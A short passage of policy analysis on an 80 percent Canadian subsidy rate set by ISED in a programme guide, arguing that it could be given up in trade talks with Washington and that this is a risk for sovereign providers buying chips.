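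Canada has already repealed its tax on large digital companies, another source of friction with Washington. The 80 percent rate would be easier to give up, because ISED set it in a programme guide and could change it without a vote in Parliament. A sovereign provider that buys chips because of the subsidy therefore takes the risk that Canada will give up the rate in trade talks.
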